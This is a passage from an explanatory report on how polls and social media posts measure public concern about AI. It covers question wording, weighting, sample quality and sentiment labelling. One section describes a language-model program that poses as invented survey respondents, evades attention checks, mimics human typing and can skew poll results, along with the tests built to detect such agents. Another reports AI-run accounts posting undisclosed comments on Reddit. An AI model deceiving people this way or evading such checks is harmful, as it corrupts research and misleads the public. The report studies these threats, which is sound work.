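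David Yeager, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this idea on the environment in 2011. When they used the traditional question, about 1% of Americans named global warming or the environment. When they asked others what would be the most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody did anything to stop it, about a quarter did. The new wording changed several things at once, because it asked about the world instead of the country and the future instead of the present, and it added a condition. Even so, a quarter of the public had evidently been thinking about the environment in a way the usual question missed. A pollster could cheaply run the same experiment on AI. It would show better than more questions about concern whether the 1% figure for AI reflects indifference or a belief that AI is a problem for the future.

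Asking about "issues" instead of "problems" doesn't seem to solve the difficulty. Will Jennings and Wlezien compared the two wordings in Britain, where Ipsos uses "issue", and found that people answered both in much the same way.

#### Do the ratings predict anything?

Ratings avoid Wlezien's problem, since a voter can call defence important while the country is at peace. But they should also help predict what people do. Suppose a voter judges candidates by how far they are from the voter's own views, weighting each issue. Candidate A is one step from the voter on the economy and four steps away on AI. Candidate B is two steps away on the economy and shares the voter's position on AI.

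If both issues count equally, A's total distance is 5 and B's is 2, so the voter should prefer B. If the economy has a weight of 0.9 and AI 0.1, A's distance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 and B's is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the voter should prefer A. If importance ratings measure those weights, a model that uses the ratings should predict people's choices better than one that weights every issue equally.

In *New Measures of Issue Salience* (1985), Richard Niemi and Larry Bartels weighted people's issue positions by newly designed survey measures of importance. The weighted models did hardly any better than the unweighted ones. One possible reason is that people don't know what drives their own choices. Another is that most people call the big issues important, so the ratings barely vary and add little. People who care about an issue also tend to take more extreme positions on it, so their positions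 already contain some of the information about importance.

Krosnick reached a more favourable result in a 1988 study of American presidential elections. He measured how much each policy issue mattered to people personally, and found that candidates' positions on an issue affected preferences more among people who cared strongly about it. But Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020), found little sign that the issues people call important have extra influence on their votes.

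If the sceptics are right, AP-NORC's 35% is a poor guide to how many people will choose a candidate because of AI. On Krosnick's account, the people to look for are the few who rate AI as personally important and hold a definite view of what should happen, and a share of the whole public can't identify them. A pollster would have to ask about importance, positions on AI policy and the vote in the same survey, then compare the people who care most with everyone else.

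## How well survey samples represent the public

Many AI polls rely on people who sign up online to answer surveys. Like people who post online about AI, these volunteers choose to take part, so a poll is not automatically a better guide to the public than a count of posts. It is better only if the pollster also reaches people who are rarely online or can correct for having missed them.

### How pollsters find people

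Pew recruits its survey panel by mailing letters to homes chosen at random from the Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. In July 2026, as Daniller and colleagues report, Pew asked 4,173 panel members to take a survey and 3,554 did, a response rate of 85%. But the rate falls to 3% if we also count the people who never joined after the original invitation and those who have since left.

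NORC also recruits its panel from randomly chosen homes, by mail, telephone and sometimes in person. Gallup and Quinnipiac call people at random, and Annenberg surveys a probability panel online.

For each poll, YouGov selects members of its opt-in panel so that the sample's traits roughly match those of the adult population even before weighting. Prolific instead lets members choose which studies to take. Blue Rose Research surveys people online and weights their answers to represent registered voters, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025). The AI Policy Institute also uses web panels, and it surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days in June for its *AI Toplines* (2026).

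### What weighting can correct

Suppose half of all adults are under 50, but an online poll gets 70% of its answers from them. Pollsters can correct for this by giving each answer a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample.

| Group | Population (%) | Sample (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50 | 70 | 50/70 = 0.71 |
| 50 and over | 50 | 30 | 50/30 = 1.67 |

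With these weights, each group counts for half of the result, which removes any error that came from having too many younger people.

Suppose heavy internet users are 40% of adults under 50 and 20% of older adults, or 30% of all adults. In an online poll, they make up 60% of the younger respondents and 40% of the older ones. Weighting by age multiplies heavy and light users of the same age by the same number, so it doesn't change the share of heavy users in either age group. After weighting, heavy users are still 50% of the sample. Weighting by education, race and region wouldn't help either if heavy users were like everyone else in those respects.

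A pollster could weight by internet use, but would need a reliable figure for how many people are heavy users. Pew has one from a separate survey that it recruits by mail, and for several years it has weighted its panel by how often people go online. The AI Policy Institute weighted its June poll by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and whether people had passed attention checks, but not by internet use.

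A survey sample with far too many AI users would make the public look slightly less worried about AI in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of non-users. These groups made up 34%, 45% and 21% of adults, which gives a total of 39%. In a badly skewed online sample with 50% heavy users, 40% light users and 10% non-users, the total would be 36%. The error could go the other way for questions about extinction, since frequent users were the more worried group when YouGov asked about that in 2023.

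#### Effective sample size

Weighting costs precision because a few people with large weights can sway the result. Pollsters often measure the loss with the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 1,000 people had answered the poll in the example, the weights would add up to 1,000 and the squares of the weights to about 1,190. The effective sample size would be 1,000²/1,190, or about 840. The design effect is the ratio of the actual sample size to the effective one, here about 1.19.

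The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for the 1,330 respondents to its February–March survey. The effective sample size is therefore about 790 (1,330/1.68), which gives a margin of error of 3.5 points, the same as the published one. The AI Policy Institute's published margin of 4.2 points implies an effective sample size of about 540 from 1,007 respondents.

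Estimates for subgroups lose precision too. Annenberg's summer survey included 213 adults under 30. If the survey's overall design effect of 1.67 applied to them, their answers would be about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 128 people, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points.

Interviewing more volunteers makes an opt-in poll more precise, but it doesn't reduce the error from any difference that weighting has missed.

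#### Interviewing the same people again

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the winter and the summer, which allows the kind of check Converse made for non-attitudes. Their two answers about how they expected AI to affect the country had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation would be 1 if everyone had repeated their answer, and about 0 if everyone had guessed both times.

Converse's mixture model assumes that some people always repeat their answer and everyone else guesses. If the two groups favour the same answers overall, the correlation equals the share of people who repeat their answer. A correlation of 0.64 would then mean that about 64 people in 100 had a settled view of AI, compared with 30 in 100 on Converse's typical question.

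That comparison somewhat overstates how stable AI opinion is. Converse's interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's about four months, and Annenberg's calculation covers only 1,089 people, so it probably leaves out those who were not sure. The 0.64 could also mean that nearly everyone had a view but moved a step or so on the five-point scale. It would take a third interview to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, most people who gave an opinion were not making it up on the spot.

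### False answers in opt-in samples

Opt-in panels pay for each completed survey, so some members click through as many as they can without answering truthfully. Pew Research Center calls them bogus respondents. Pew (2023) compared opt-in samples and probability panels with government figures on 28 subjects such as health, work and voting, and the average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability panels.

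Errors in opt-in polls are worst for young adults. In a 2022 Pew survey, 12% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* puts the true share at 0% after rounding. Many of these people were probably also lying about their age, since researchers seek out young respondents and claiming to be young may bring in more paid surveys.

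Opt-in polls can produce false news. In December 2023, one found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question a month later, 3% agreed. The politics site Good Authority pointed out that the 20% figure came from the Economist/YouGov poll. That poll is also a regular source of figures on AI.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways to detect bogus respondents among 11,114 opt-in participants whom Pew surveyed in November 2024. The true answer to each of four trap questions was almost certainly no. Yet 10% of participants claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% claimed to use Fizzypress, a social network that Pew made up. Overall, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

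Some of these people say yes to almost anything. Before any screening, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, as did 10% of those who claimed to be under 30. In the probability panels that Pew tested in 2023, the share was 1% to 2%. Opt-in respondents were also more likely to choose whichever answer came first, by an average of 7 points, and removing those who failed the traps cut that to 3 points. Mercer couldn't tell how many respondents were bogus. A commercial screening system flagged nearly half the sample, and matching people to voter records made the data worse because many honest people refused to give their names.

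Bogus answers distort small percentages far more than large ones. Suppose 7% of a sample always picks the alarming answer. If 70% of the other respondents are concerned about AI, the poll will report 72%. If 1% of the others hold some extreme view, the poll will report 8%. So opt-in polls are more trustworthy when they find that most people are worried about AI than when they find a small group with an extreme view.

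The wide age gap in concern about extinction in YouGov's 2023 poll, and the 10% of respondents who were concerned about every cause listed, could also come partly from people who said yes to everything and claimed to be young. Pew's finding that concern has recently grown among young adults doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a probability panel.

### Language models that answer surveys

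People who cheat on paid surveys can now have software answer for them. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that reads a survey page, passes each question to a language model and enters the reply. He used OpenAI's o4-mini, a far weaker model than those available in late 2026. A prompt of about 500 words gave the model an age, sex, race, education, income and home state, and the program recorded its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

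Westwood ran each main experiment 300 times, with the program answering as a new invented person each time. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Its knowledge might have given it away, because it named 75% of state capitals, which few people could do.

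Westwood also showed that someone could instruct such a program to push a poll towards one side. In an evenly split poll of 1,000 people, adding just 20 fake responses to one side would raise that side's share from 50% to 51%.

Some survey researchers think Westwood overstated the danger from fake respondents. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that he tested a program that had been given a survey link, and that getting fake people into a panel and keeping their accounts credible for months is much harder. They also complained that he withheld his code. Two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, which gives those two some stake in the answer.

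In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of survey methods, accepted that the threat to opt-in polls was real but thought Pew's panel was safe because cheating on it would earn too little. She estimated that someone running five fake accounts on opt-in sites could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, which comes to at most about $22.

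#### How common they are

Two studies from 2026 measured how common such programs are, and both found large differences between platforms. The first, published in April and described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as likely to contain text not written by a human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not check it.

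In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published a more open test in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that humans rarely failed and ordinary AI agents often failed. One looked for unnatural typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The five tests caught every commercial agent given simple instructions, but wrongly flagged 2.4% of the humans.

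| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test (%) |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4 |
| Prolific | 6.0 |
| Verasight | 8.6 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8 |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8 |
| Clickworker | 14.3 |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6 |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0 |

Each online sample had only 76 to 205 people, so the figures are rough. Some of those who failed were probably humans pasting in text, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' rates are so much higher than those in the April study. They had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. The tests never caught it, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while people earned $1. That gap discourages people who cheat for money, but not someone willing to pay to sway a result, and such agents may become cheaper to run.

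The low rate on Prolific matters because the Existential Risk Observatory and Hoes and Gilardi both recruited there. But real people can also ask a chatbot for help, particularly with open questions, which they have to answer in their own words. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% of respondents said they had used AI on such questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question.

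Part of the rise in the share of people naming AI in the Observatory's open question, which asks for three likely causes of human extinction, could come from respondents using chatbots to answer. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the time of the first survey, and a chatbot asked this question may well include AI. The Observatory could check by looking at how people typed their answers.

### Interest in the topic

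People are more likely to answer a survey if its subject interests them. In a 2004 experiment, Robert Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko invited groups such as teachers and new parents to take surveys on different subjects. The odds of taking part were about 40% higher when the subject was likely to interest the group. Similarly, a survey advertised as being about AI would attract people who already have views on it, whether hopeful or fearful, and make the public seem more engaged than it is.

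The size of the error depends on how many people don't answer and how different they are:

error = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

In Pew's July survey, 15% of the panel members invited did not answer. Even if those who answered were 20 points more concerned about AI than those who didn't, the error would be only 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. Recruitment to the panel could cause a larger error, because only 3% of the people Pew originally set out to recruit end up answering. If that 3% were 5 points more concerned than everyone else, even after weighting, the error would be almost 5 points. But people joined the panel without knowing that they would be asked about AI, so probably few joined because of an interest in AI. Many might have joined because of an interest in public affairs, which could still affect the answers.

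On Prolific, people usually see a study's title before they choose it, so the topic can affect who takes part in each study. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving the study a vague title.

Low response rates are one reason some pollsters no longer treat random selection as a guarantee of quality. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that the industry should rethink how it judges probability surveys. They work for Verasight, which sells both probability and non-probability surveys. Kennedy also accepts that poor weighting made some recent probability polls on elections far off, and that opt-in polls can match probability polls when the aim is only to estimate what adults as a whole think.

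### Opt-in and probability results on AI

The next table compares similar questions about AI. The last column is the opt-in figure minus the probability figure.

| What people reported | Opt-in sample (%) | Probability sample (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI service in the past week | 55 (Blue Rose, November–December 2025) | 50 (Ipsos, March 2026) | +5 |
| Use AI regularly, or almost every day | 23 (YouGov, February 2026) | 22 (Annenberg, February–March 2026) | +1 |
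| Pessimistic about AI's impact on society, or expect a negative impact on the country | 39 (Blue Rose, January 2026) | 42 (Annenberg, February–March 2026) | −3 |
| More concerned than excited | 56 (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 52 (Pew, June 2026) | +4 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 9 (Pew, June 2026) | +9 |
| AI is advancing too fast | 71 (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 63 (Pew, February 2026) | +8 |

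The gaps range from 1 to 9 points, and differences in wording probably explain much of them. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 19% chose "totally neutral", while 37% of Pew's respondents said they were equally concerned and excited, so fewer of Pew's respondents took a side. Among people who did, the AI Policy Institute's volunteers were less worried than Pew's respondents, with 76% concerned compared with 85%.

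In the first row, 3,382 of Blue Rose's 5,660 respondents, or 60%, had used an AI service in the past week. Weighting seems to have lowered that to about 55%, since Aigazine reports that 45% in the poll were non-users. The weighted figure is still higher than the 50% that Ipsos (2026) found in a probability panel three months later and the 52% that SSRS (2026) found in another in February. Blue Rose's figure is for registered voters and the others are for all adults, but the pattern is consistent with online volunteers using AI more than other people.

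Two surveys can differ much more than this because of wording or the choice of panel. In February 2026, about half of the adults in Pew's panel did not use chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). In Annenberg's survey, which began the same week, only 16% said they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. Both samples were random, but Annenberg asked about AI in general, which includes much more than chatbots. Opt-in panels also differ from one another. EMI Research Solutions, a company that supplies survey samples, found that ChatGPT use ranged from 26% in one panel to 55% in another.

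Online volunteers can't explain the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and Gallup's 1%, because neither pollster used them.

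## Who posts online about AI and how far posts represent the public

Social media posts are an appealing way to measure how much the public cares about AI risk because people write them unprompted and in their own words. Unlike poll respondents, whom pollsters choose, people who post select themselves by using a platform, posting on it and picking AI as their subject. Researchers then have to find the posts and judge what opinion each one expresses. Each of these steps can move the result away from what the public thinks.

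### Who uses each platform

Between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults which platforms they ever use. The table shows the percentage of each group who use each of four platforms.

| Group | YouTube | TikTok | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 84 | 37 | 25 | 18 |
| Aged 18–29 | 95 | 65 | 40 | 31 |
| Aged 65 and over | 65 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Men | 85 | 31 | 27 | 23 |
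| Women | 83 | 43 | 23 | 14 |
| High school or less | 77 | 43 | 12 | 14 |
| College graduates | 90 | 28 | 36 | 22 |
| Household income under $30,000 | 77 | 44 | 16 | 14 |
| Household income $100,000 or more | 90 | 29 | 36 | 24 |
| Republicans and leaners | 84 | 33 | 20 | 20 |
| Democrats and leaners | 86 | 42 | 32 | 19 |

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 4% of adults ever use Bluesky, compared with 21% for X. Many people who "ever use" a platform rarely open it. In an early 2025 Pew survey reported by the Dallas Express, 24% of adults used TikTok daily and 10% used X daily.

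YouTube is the only platform that comes close to reaching the whole public. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who never went to college, while TikTok is more popular among people with less education, so studies of the two platforms cover quite different groups. People with more education and income tend to worry less about AI in general, so we might expect Reddit users to be somewhat less worried than the public.

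The age mix of Reddit users makes surprisingly little difference to their expected concern about AI. If they felt the same as other adults their age did in Pew's June 2026 survey, about 52% would be more concerned than excited, the same as among all adults. This estimate uses the rough share of each age group in the population. Reddit has few people over 65, the most worried group, but many under 30, who are now almost as worried.

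The political scientists Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser used the 2015 British Election Study, which interviewed a random sample of the public, to compare people who used Twitter (now X) or Facebook with people who didn't. The users were younger, better educated and more liberal. They also paid more attention to politics but were less likely to vote. After controlling for age, gender and education, Mellon and Prosser found no statistically significant differences in political attention, values or behaviour. Their sample probably included only a few hundred Twitter users, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

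The political gap between Twitter users and non-users grew after that. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* reports that Twitter users voted Labour over Conservative by 37% to 31% in 2015 and by 54% to 27% in 2017. Non-users preferred the Conservatives by 7 points in 2015 and by 6 in 2017.

### A few people write most of the posts

Most people who use a platform hardly ever post. In 2019, Pew published a study of 2,791 American adults who had shared their Twitter handles. FTI Consulting's *Unmasking the keyboard warrior* notes that the most prolific 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. The typical user in that group tweeted 138 times a month, compared with twice for the typical user in the rest. In another Pew study that year, 10% of users wrote 97% of the tweets about national politics.

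These figures predate Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, but they still circulate. Birchtree's *It's just a slice* quotes an article in which the psychologist Jay Van Bavel gives the 97% figure. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online, a claim that may rest on the same study.

An invented example shows what this does to a count of opinions. Suppose that 25 of 1,000 adults write 80% of the posts about AI, and that 60% of these heavy posters are alarmed about it, compared with 30% of everyone else. The alarmed share of posts is

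0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

and the alarmed share of people is

0.025 × 60% + 0.975 × 30% ≈ 31%

The gap between the two is

(heavy posters' share of posts − their share of people) × (their alarm − everyone else's)

or 0.775 × 30 ≈ 23 points. If only 10% of the heavy posters had been alarmed, the same sum would have given 14% of posts and about 30% of people. So concentrated posting doesn't always exaggerate alarm. It makes the result depend on the opinions of 25 people, whatever those happen to be.

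Collecting more posts doesn't help much either. Suppose a researcher gathers 1,000 posts, with 32 from each heavy poster and one each from 200 other people. The formula that pollsters use for the effective sample size of a weighted survey gives

1,000² / (25 × 32² + 200 × 1²) ≈ 39

Even if the 225 authors were a random sample of the public, an estimate from their thousand posts would be about as precise as a poll of 39 people, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points.

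Posting is less concentrated in some communities. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people in Reddit's community for ChatGPT users between December 2022 and November 2025. Since each person wrote at least one post, the busiest tenth can't have written more than 41% of the posts. That isn't directly comparable with Pew's 80%, because Pew also counted people who had an account but hardly tweeted.

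Online posts leave out the views of people who never post. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) used a large online survey from 2020 and early 2021 that asked Americans for their Twitter handles. About 14% of respondents gave one. Of the 15,160 valid accounts, 52% had ever sent a tweet and 9% had tweeted about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers could therefore read tweets about vaccines, one of the most discussed subjects in the country, from about 12 of every 1,000 people surveyed. Some of the others must have tweeted about vaccines from accounts they didn't share, but most probably hadn't.

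#### What readers see

In a 2024 review of earlier studies, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Van Bavel argued that this concentration gives readers a false idea of what other people think. In a passage that appears in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Social media makes you weird* (2024), they cite findings that 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content, and that 0.1% of users shared 80% of fake news. People who mostly read posts can mistake the opinions of a few hyperactive accounts for the norm.

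Ranking software adds to the effect, because platforms promote posts that get reactions. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in 2023 by comparing people's ranked feeds with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The ranked feeds contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents. People who judge online opinion about AI from such a feed therefore see a selection that favours strong feelings, whether fear or enthusiasm.

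Researchers who collect every matching post avoid only some of this. Dai and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than two comments and gave more weight to posts with many votes and comments, which favored posts that Reddit had shown to more people.

Readers of social media aren't especially extreme themselves. NatCen's *Politics and social media*, from the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people who get their political news mainly from social media were less interested in politics than people who use other sources (47% had little or no interest, compared with 30%). They were also slightly less likely to hold extreme left-wing or right-wing views (26% compared with 32%).

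### Who posts about AI

People with a professional stake in AI write a large share of the posts about it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries in the two months after its release. A language model inferred the jobs of about 494,000 of these users from their profiles. Computer programmers contributed 14% of the tweets, general and operations managers 11% and graphic designers 9%. Programmers and designers make up far smaller shares of any country's workforce.

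Users were more likely to post something positive if their jobs needed more mathematics, and less likely if their jobs needed more writing. Programmers joined the discussion early and writers late. The tweets grew more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this to newcomers being more sceptical, rather than to early users changing their minds, because people who first tweeted later were less positive on average.

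In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) looked at more than 3 million English-language tweets from January 2019 to March 2023. For each of 30 occupations, they compared its share of the people tweeting about generative AI with its share of the people in a random sample of tweets. Only streamers made up a smaller share of the people tweeting about generative AI, and lawyers, teachers and salespeople all made up a larger one.

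Miyazaki and colleagues conclude that interest had spread well beyond the technology industry, which seems right. But both sets of shares must add up to 100%, so if nearly every listed occupation was over-represented, people whose profiles named none of them were presumably under-represented. Those people are probably more like the general public than people who list "data scientist" in their profiles.

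The share of posts about AI in a community that isn't dedicated to AI is a better measure of salience. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) measured this share in r/teenagers, a general Reddit community. A keyword filter matched 0.43% of posts from 2023 to 2025 and 1.08% from January to July 2026. The number of posts about AI rose by about two-thirds, from roughly 260 a month to 430, while total posts fell by a third, which accounts for about half of the increase in share.

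Teenagers could have written about anything, so this is the closest platform equivalent to Gallup's open question. Both results are about 1%, but this one counts posts instead of people, and a post that matches "AI" might be about homework or a chatbot's jokes, so the similarity doesn't mean much.

### Finding the posts and labelling them

Keyword searches return a lot of irrelevant material. For a supplement to *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), researchers collected 300 tweets in the spring of 2019 by searching for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Only 172 were about artificial intelligence, and some of the rest were about the basketball player Allen Iverson. Eight of the 172 relevant tweets, or about 5%, concerned existential risk, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 9%.

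Miyazaki and colleagues had the same problem with Copilot, an AI programming tool whose name also means a second pilot. They labelled 400 tweets by hand and trained a program to tell the two meanings apart. Such a program can't recover posts that the search missed, such as one by someone who is worried about "robots" but doesn't use the word AI. Rauchfleisch and colleagues kept only tweets that named ChatGPT, so they would have missed tweets about AI in general.

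Researchers then use software to label the opinion in each post. The software usually measures sentiment, which isn't the same as concern about risk. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit communities about chatbots and AI companies, dated October 2022 to December 2025. The researchers labelled 38% of the posts negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. Many of the complaints were about products. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, for example, some users protested that they had lost a friend. The software would label such a post negative, although its author wanted the AI back.

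Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked their software's labels against three people's readings of 150 posts. The software agreed with the readers fairly well, scoring 0.82 out of 1, but human readers can be wrong about what an author thinks. William J. Brady, a psychologist who studies outrage online, asked people on Twitter how outraged they were when they posted, and found that observers tended to see more outrage than the people reported. If people also overestimate fear, labels based on their judgements will exaggerate alarm about AI.

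#### Tweets against the same person's survey answers

Joseph and colleagues had tweets and survey answers from the same people, so they could check stance labels directly. They took 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and vaccines, written by 1,129 people. Two researchers judged whether each tweeter was for, against or neutral, and a third settled disagreements. The team then compared these judgements with the tweeters' survey answers.

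In the survey, 44% were neutral about vaccines and 37% about lockdowns, but the researchers identified almost none of these people from their tweets. This may be partly because people tweet once they have made up their minds, while polls also reach people who are still deciding.

When a person's tweet and survey answer both showed a clear side, they usually agreed. But about 30% of the people whose tweets looked favourable to vaccines or masks had given an unfavourable answer in the survey, and about 25% of those whose tweets looked opposed to Trump had said in the survey that they supported him. Some had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, but that can't explain every mismatch, because two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a tweet and a survey answer did over the same length of time.

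The 30% figure is probably too high for a typical set of tweets. Joseph and colleagues picked similar numbers of vaccine supporters and opponents to label, but the survey had three times as many supporters as opponents (43% and 14%). With that mix, about 12% of the people who looked pro-vaccine would have been opponents.

The shortage of posts from neutral people is a bigger problem when the topic is AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% of adults were equally concerned and excited about AI. If they post as little as the neutral people in Joseph and colleagues' study, online discussion of AI will look split between two camps, even though more than a third of the public belongs to neither.

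### Are posts more worried than polls?

Most studies of posts about AI have found more enthusiasm than polls did. Two more studies of posts are *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), which analysed discussion of AI on Reddit, and *It Listens Better Than My Therapist* (2025), which analysed social media comments about using chatbots for mental health.

| Posts | Balance of opinion | Nearest poll result |
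|---|---|---|
| Generative AI on Twitter, 2019–2023 (Miyazaki and colleagues) | Mostly positive | 38% more concerned than excited (Pew, December 2022) |
| ChatGPT on Twitter, winter 2022–23 (Rauchfleisch and colleagues) | 31% positive, 18% negative | The same |
| AI on Reddit, 2023 (*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*) | Positive overall | 52% more concerned than excited (Pew, summer 2023) |
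| Chatbots for mental health (*It Listens Better Than My Therapist*) | 20% positive, 8% negative | 79% would not want to use one (Pew) |
| Chatbots on Reddit, 2022–2025 (Rahimzadeh and colleagues) | 20% positive, 38% negative | 50% more concerned than excited (Pew, June 2025) |

The mental health comments differed most clearly from public opinion. Among comments that took a side, 72% were positive, while about four in five adults told Pew that they wouldn't want to use a chatbot for this. People who had tried it were overwhelmingly positive, and they had more reason to comment than people who had never considered it.

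Even Rahimzadeh and colleagues' Reddit posts, the most negative in the table, had only about two negative posts for each positive one, while Pew's latest survey found almost six concerned adults for each excited one. Negative sentiment in posts is very different from concern about AI, since a chatbot's fans can be angry about an update, but nothing here suggests that these Reddit users are more alarmed than the public.

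*AI as We Describe It* (2025) examined how news articles, press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit portrayed the use of language models in health between December 2022 and December 2024. The portrayals were generally positive and became more so. Posts on TikTok and Reddit, where ordinary users make most of the material, were less likely to mention risks.

Some online communities are more negative about AI than others. Illustrators were by far the most negative of the occupations Miyazaki and colleagues studied, mainly because companies had trained image generators on artists' work without permission. On Reddit in 2023, general communities such as r/technology and r/Futurology had more negative posts than positive ones, unlike Reddit discussion of AI as a whole.

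Bluesky has a reputation for hostility to AI. When its developers released Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds, in early 2026, it soon became the second-most-blocked account on the platform. But blocking an account takes little effort, and a block could reflect fear of AI or just annoyance at an unwanted feature. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of users of Bluesky and the similar network Mastodon, argues that "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" are too crude to describe their views.

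On the platforms that researchers have studied most, posts expressed less alarm about AI than poll responses did, which is evidence against the claim that worry about AI is mainly an online phenomenon. The evidence on extinction is thinner. Dai and colleagues found that about 1% to 2% of posts on r/ChatGPT were about societal collapse or an existential threat. Members of r/ChatGPT joined a community about a product they use, so this finding is weak evidence about the small groups that discuss AI safety for a living, or about posts on X after the warnings of September 2026.

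### Automated posts and shrinking access

Some accounts that post about AI are automated. Miyazaki and colleagues used Botometer, a tool that scores how automated an account looks, to check only the 127,547 accounts with more than five tweets in their data. They classed 13,315 as bots and removed their 872,893 tweets, which would otherwise have made up 22% of the dataset. These accounts averaged about 66 tweets each, compared with about three for everyone else. Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser warned in a 2020 paper that Botometer wrongly flags many humans as bots.

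Promotional posts can distort the data even when no bots are involved. After ChatGPT's release, the words that most distinguished tweets tagged #AI from ordinary tweets included "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange. Miyazaki and colleagues found that posts about cryptocurrency caused most of the jump in positive sentiment about AI in early 2023. People selling cryptocurrency had started using the hashtag, so a chart of that period would seem to show the public warming to AI.

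Language models have made automated posts much harder to spot. In 2025, moderators of the Reddit community r/changemyview revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there over several months without telling members. Botometer checks for the habits of older bots, which a program that argues fluently and posts at a human pace may not have. Many people also use chatbots to polish their own posts, and researchers can't easily tell these from fully automated ones.

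People can't reliably identify AI-generated pictures and video. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) followed r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community where people vote on whether something is AI-made. The community became steadily more suspicious of everything. The odds that it would mistake real material for AI rose by about 16% a month, and in some recent months its votes on real items were split almost evenly.

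Researchers have also lost access to much of the data. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, which is why the tweets collected by Rauchfleisch and colleagues stop in February of that year and those collected by Miyazaki and colleagues stop in March. The best published counts of opinion on Twitter therefore describe a period when most Americans had never used a chatbot. Reddit cut off Pushshift, a large public archive of its posts, a few months after Twitter's change, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Copies of Reddit's data still circulate, which helps explain why so many recent studies are about Reddit.

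### Can researchers correct for the bias?

The simplest correction is to count people instead of posts. Miyazaki and colleagues averaged each user's tweets before averaging across users, so that someone with 500 tweets counted as much as someone with one. In the invented example above, counting each of the 225 authors once gives 75 alarmed people, or 33%, which is close to the true 31%. The correction works that well only because the 200 occasional posters in the example had the same views as people who never post. In reality, people who post about AI even once probably care about it more than people who don't.

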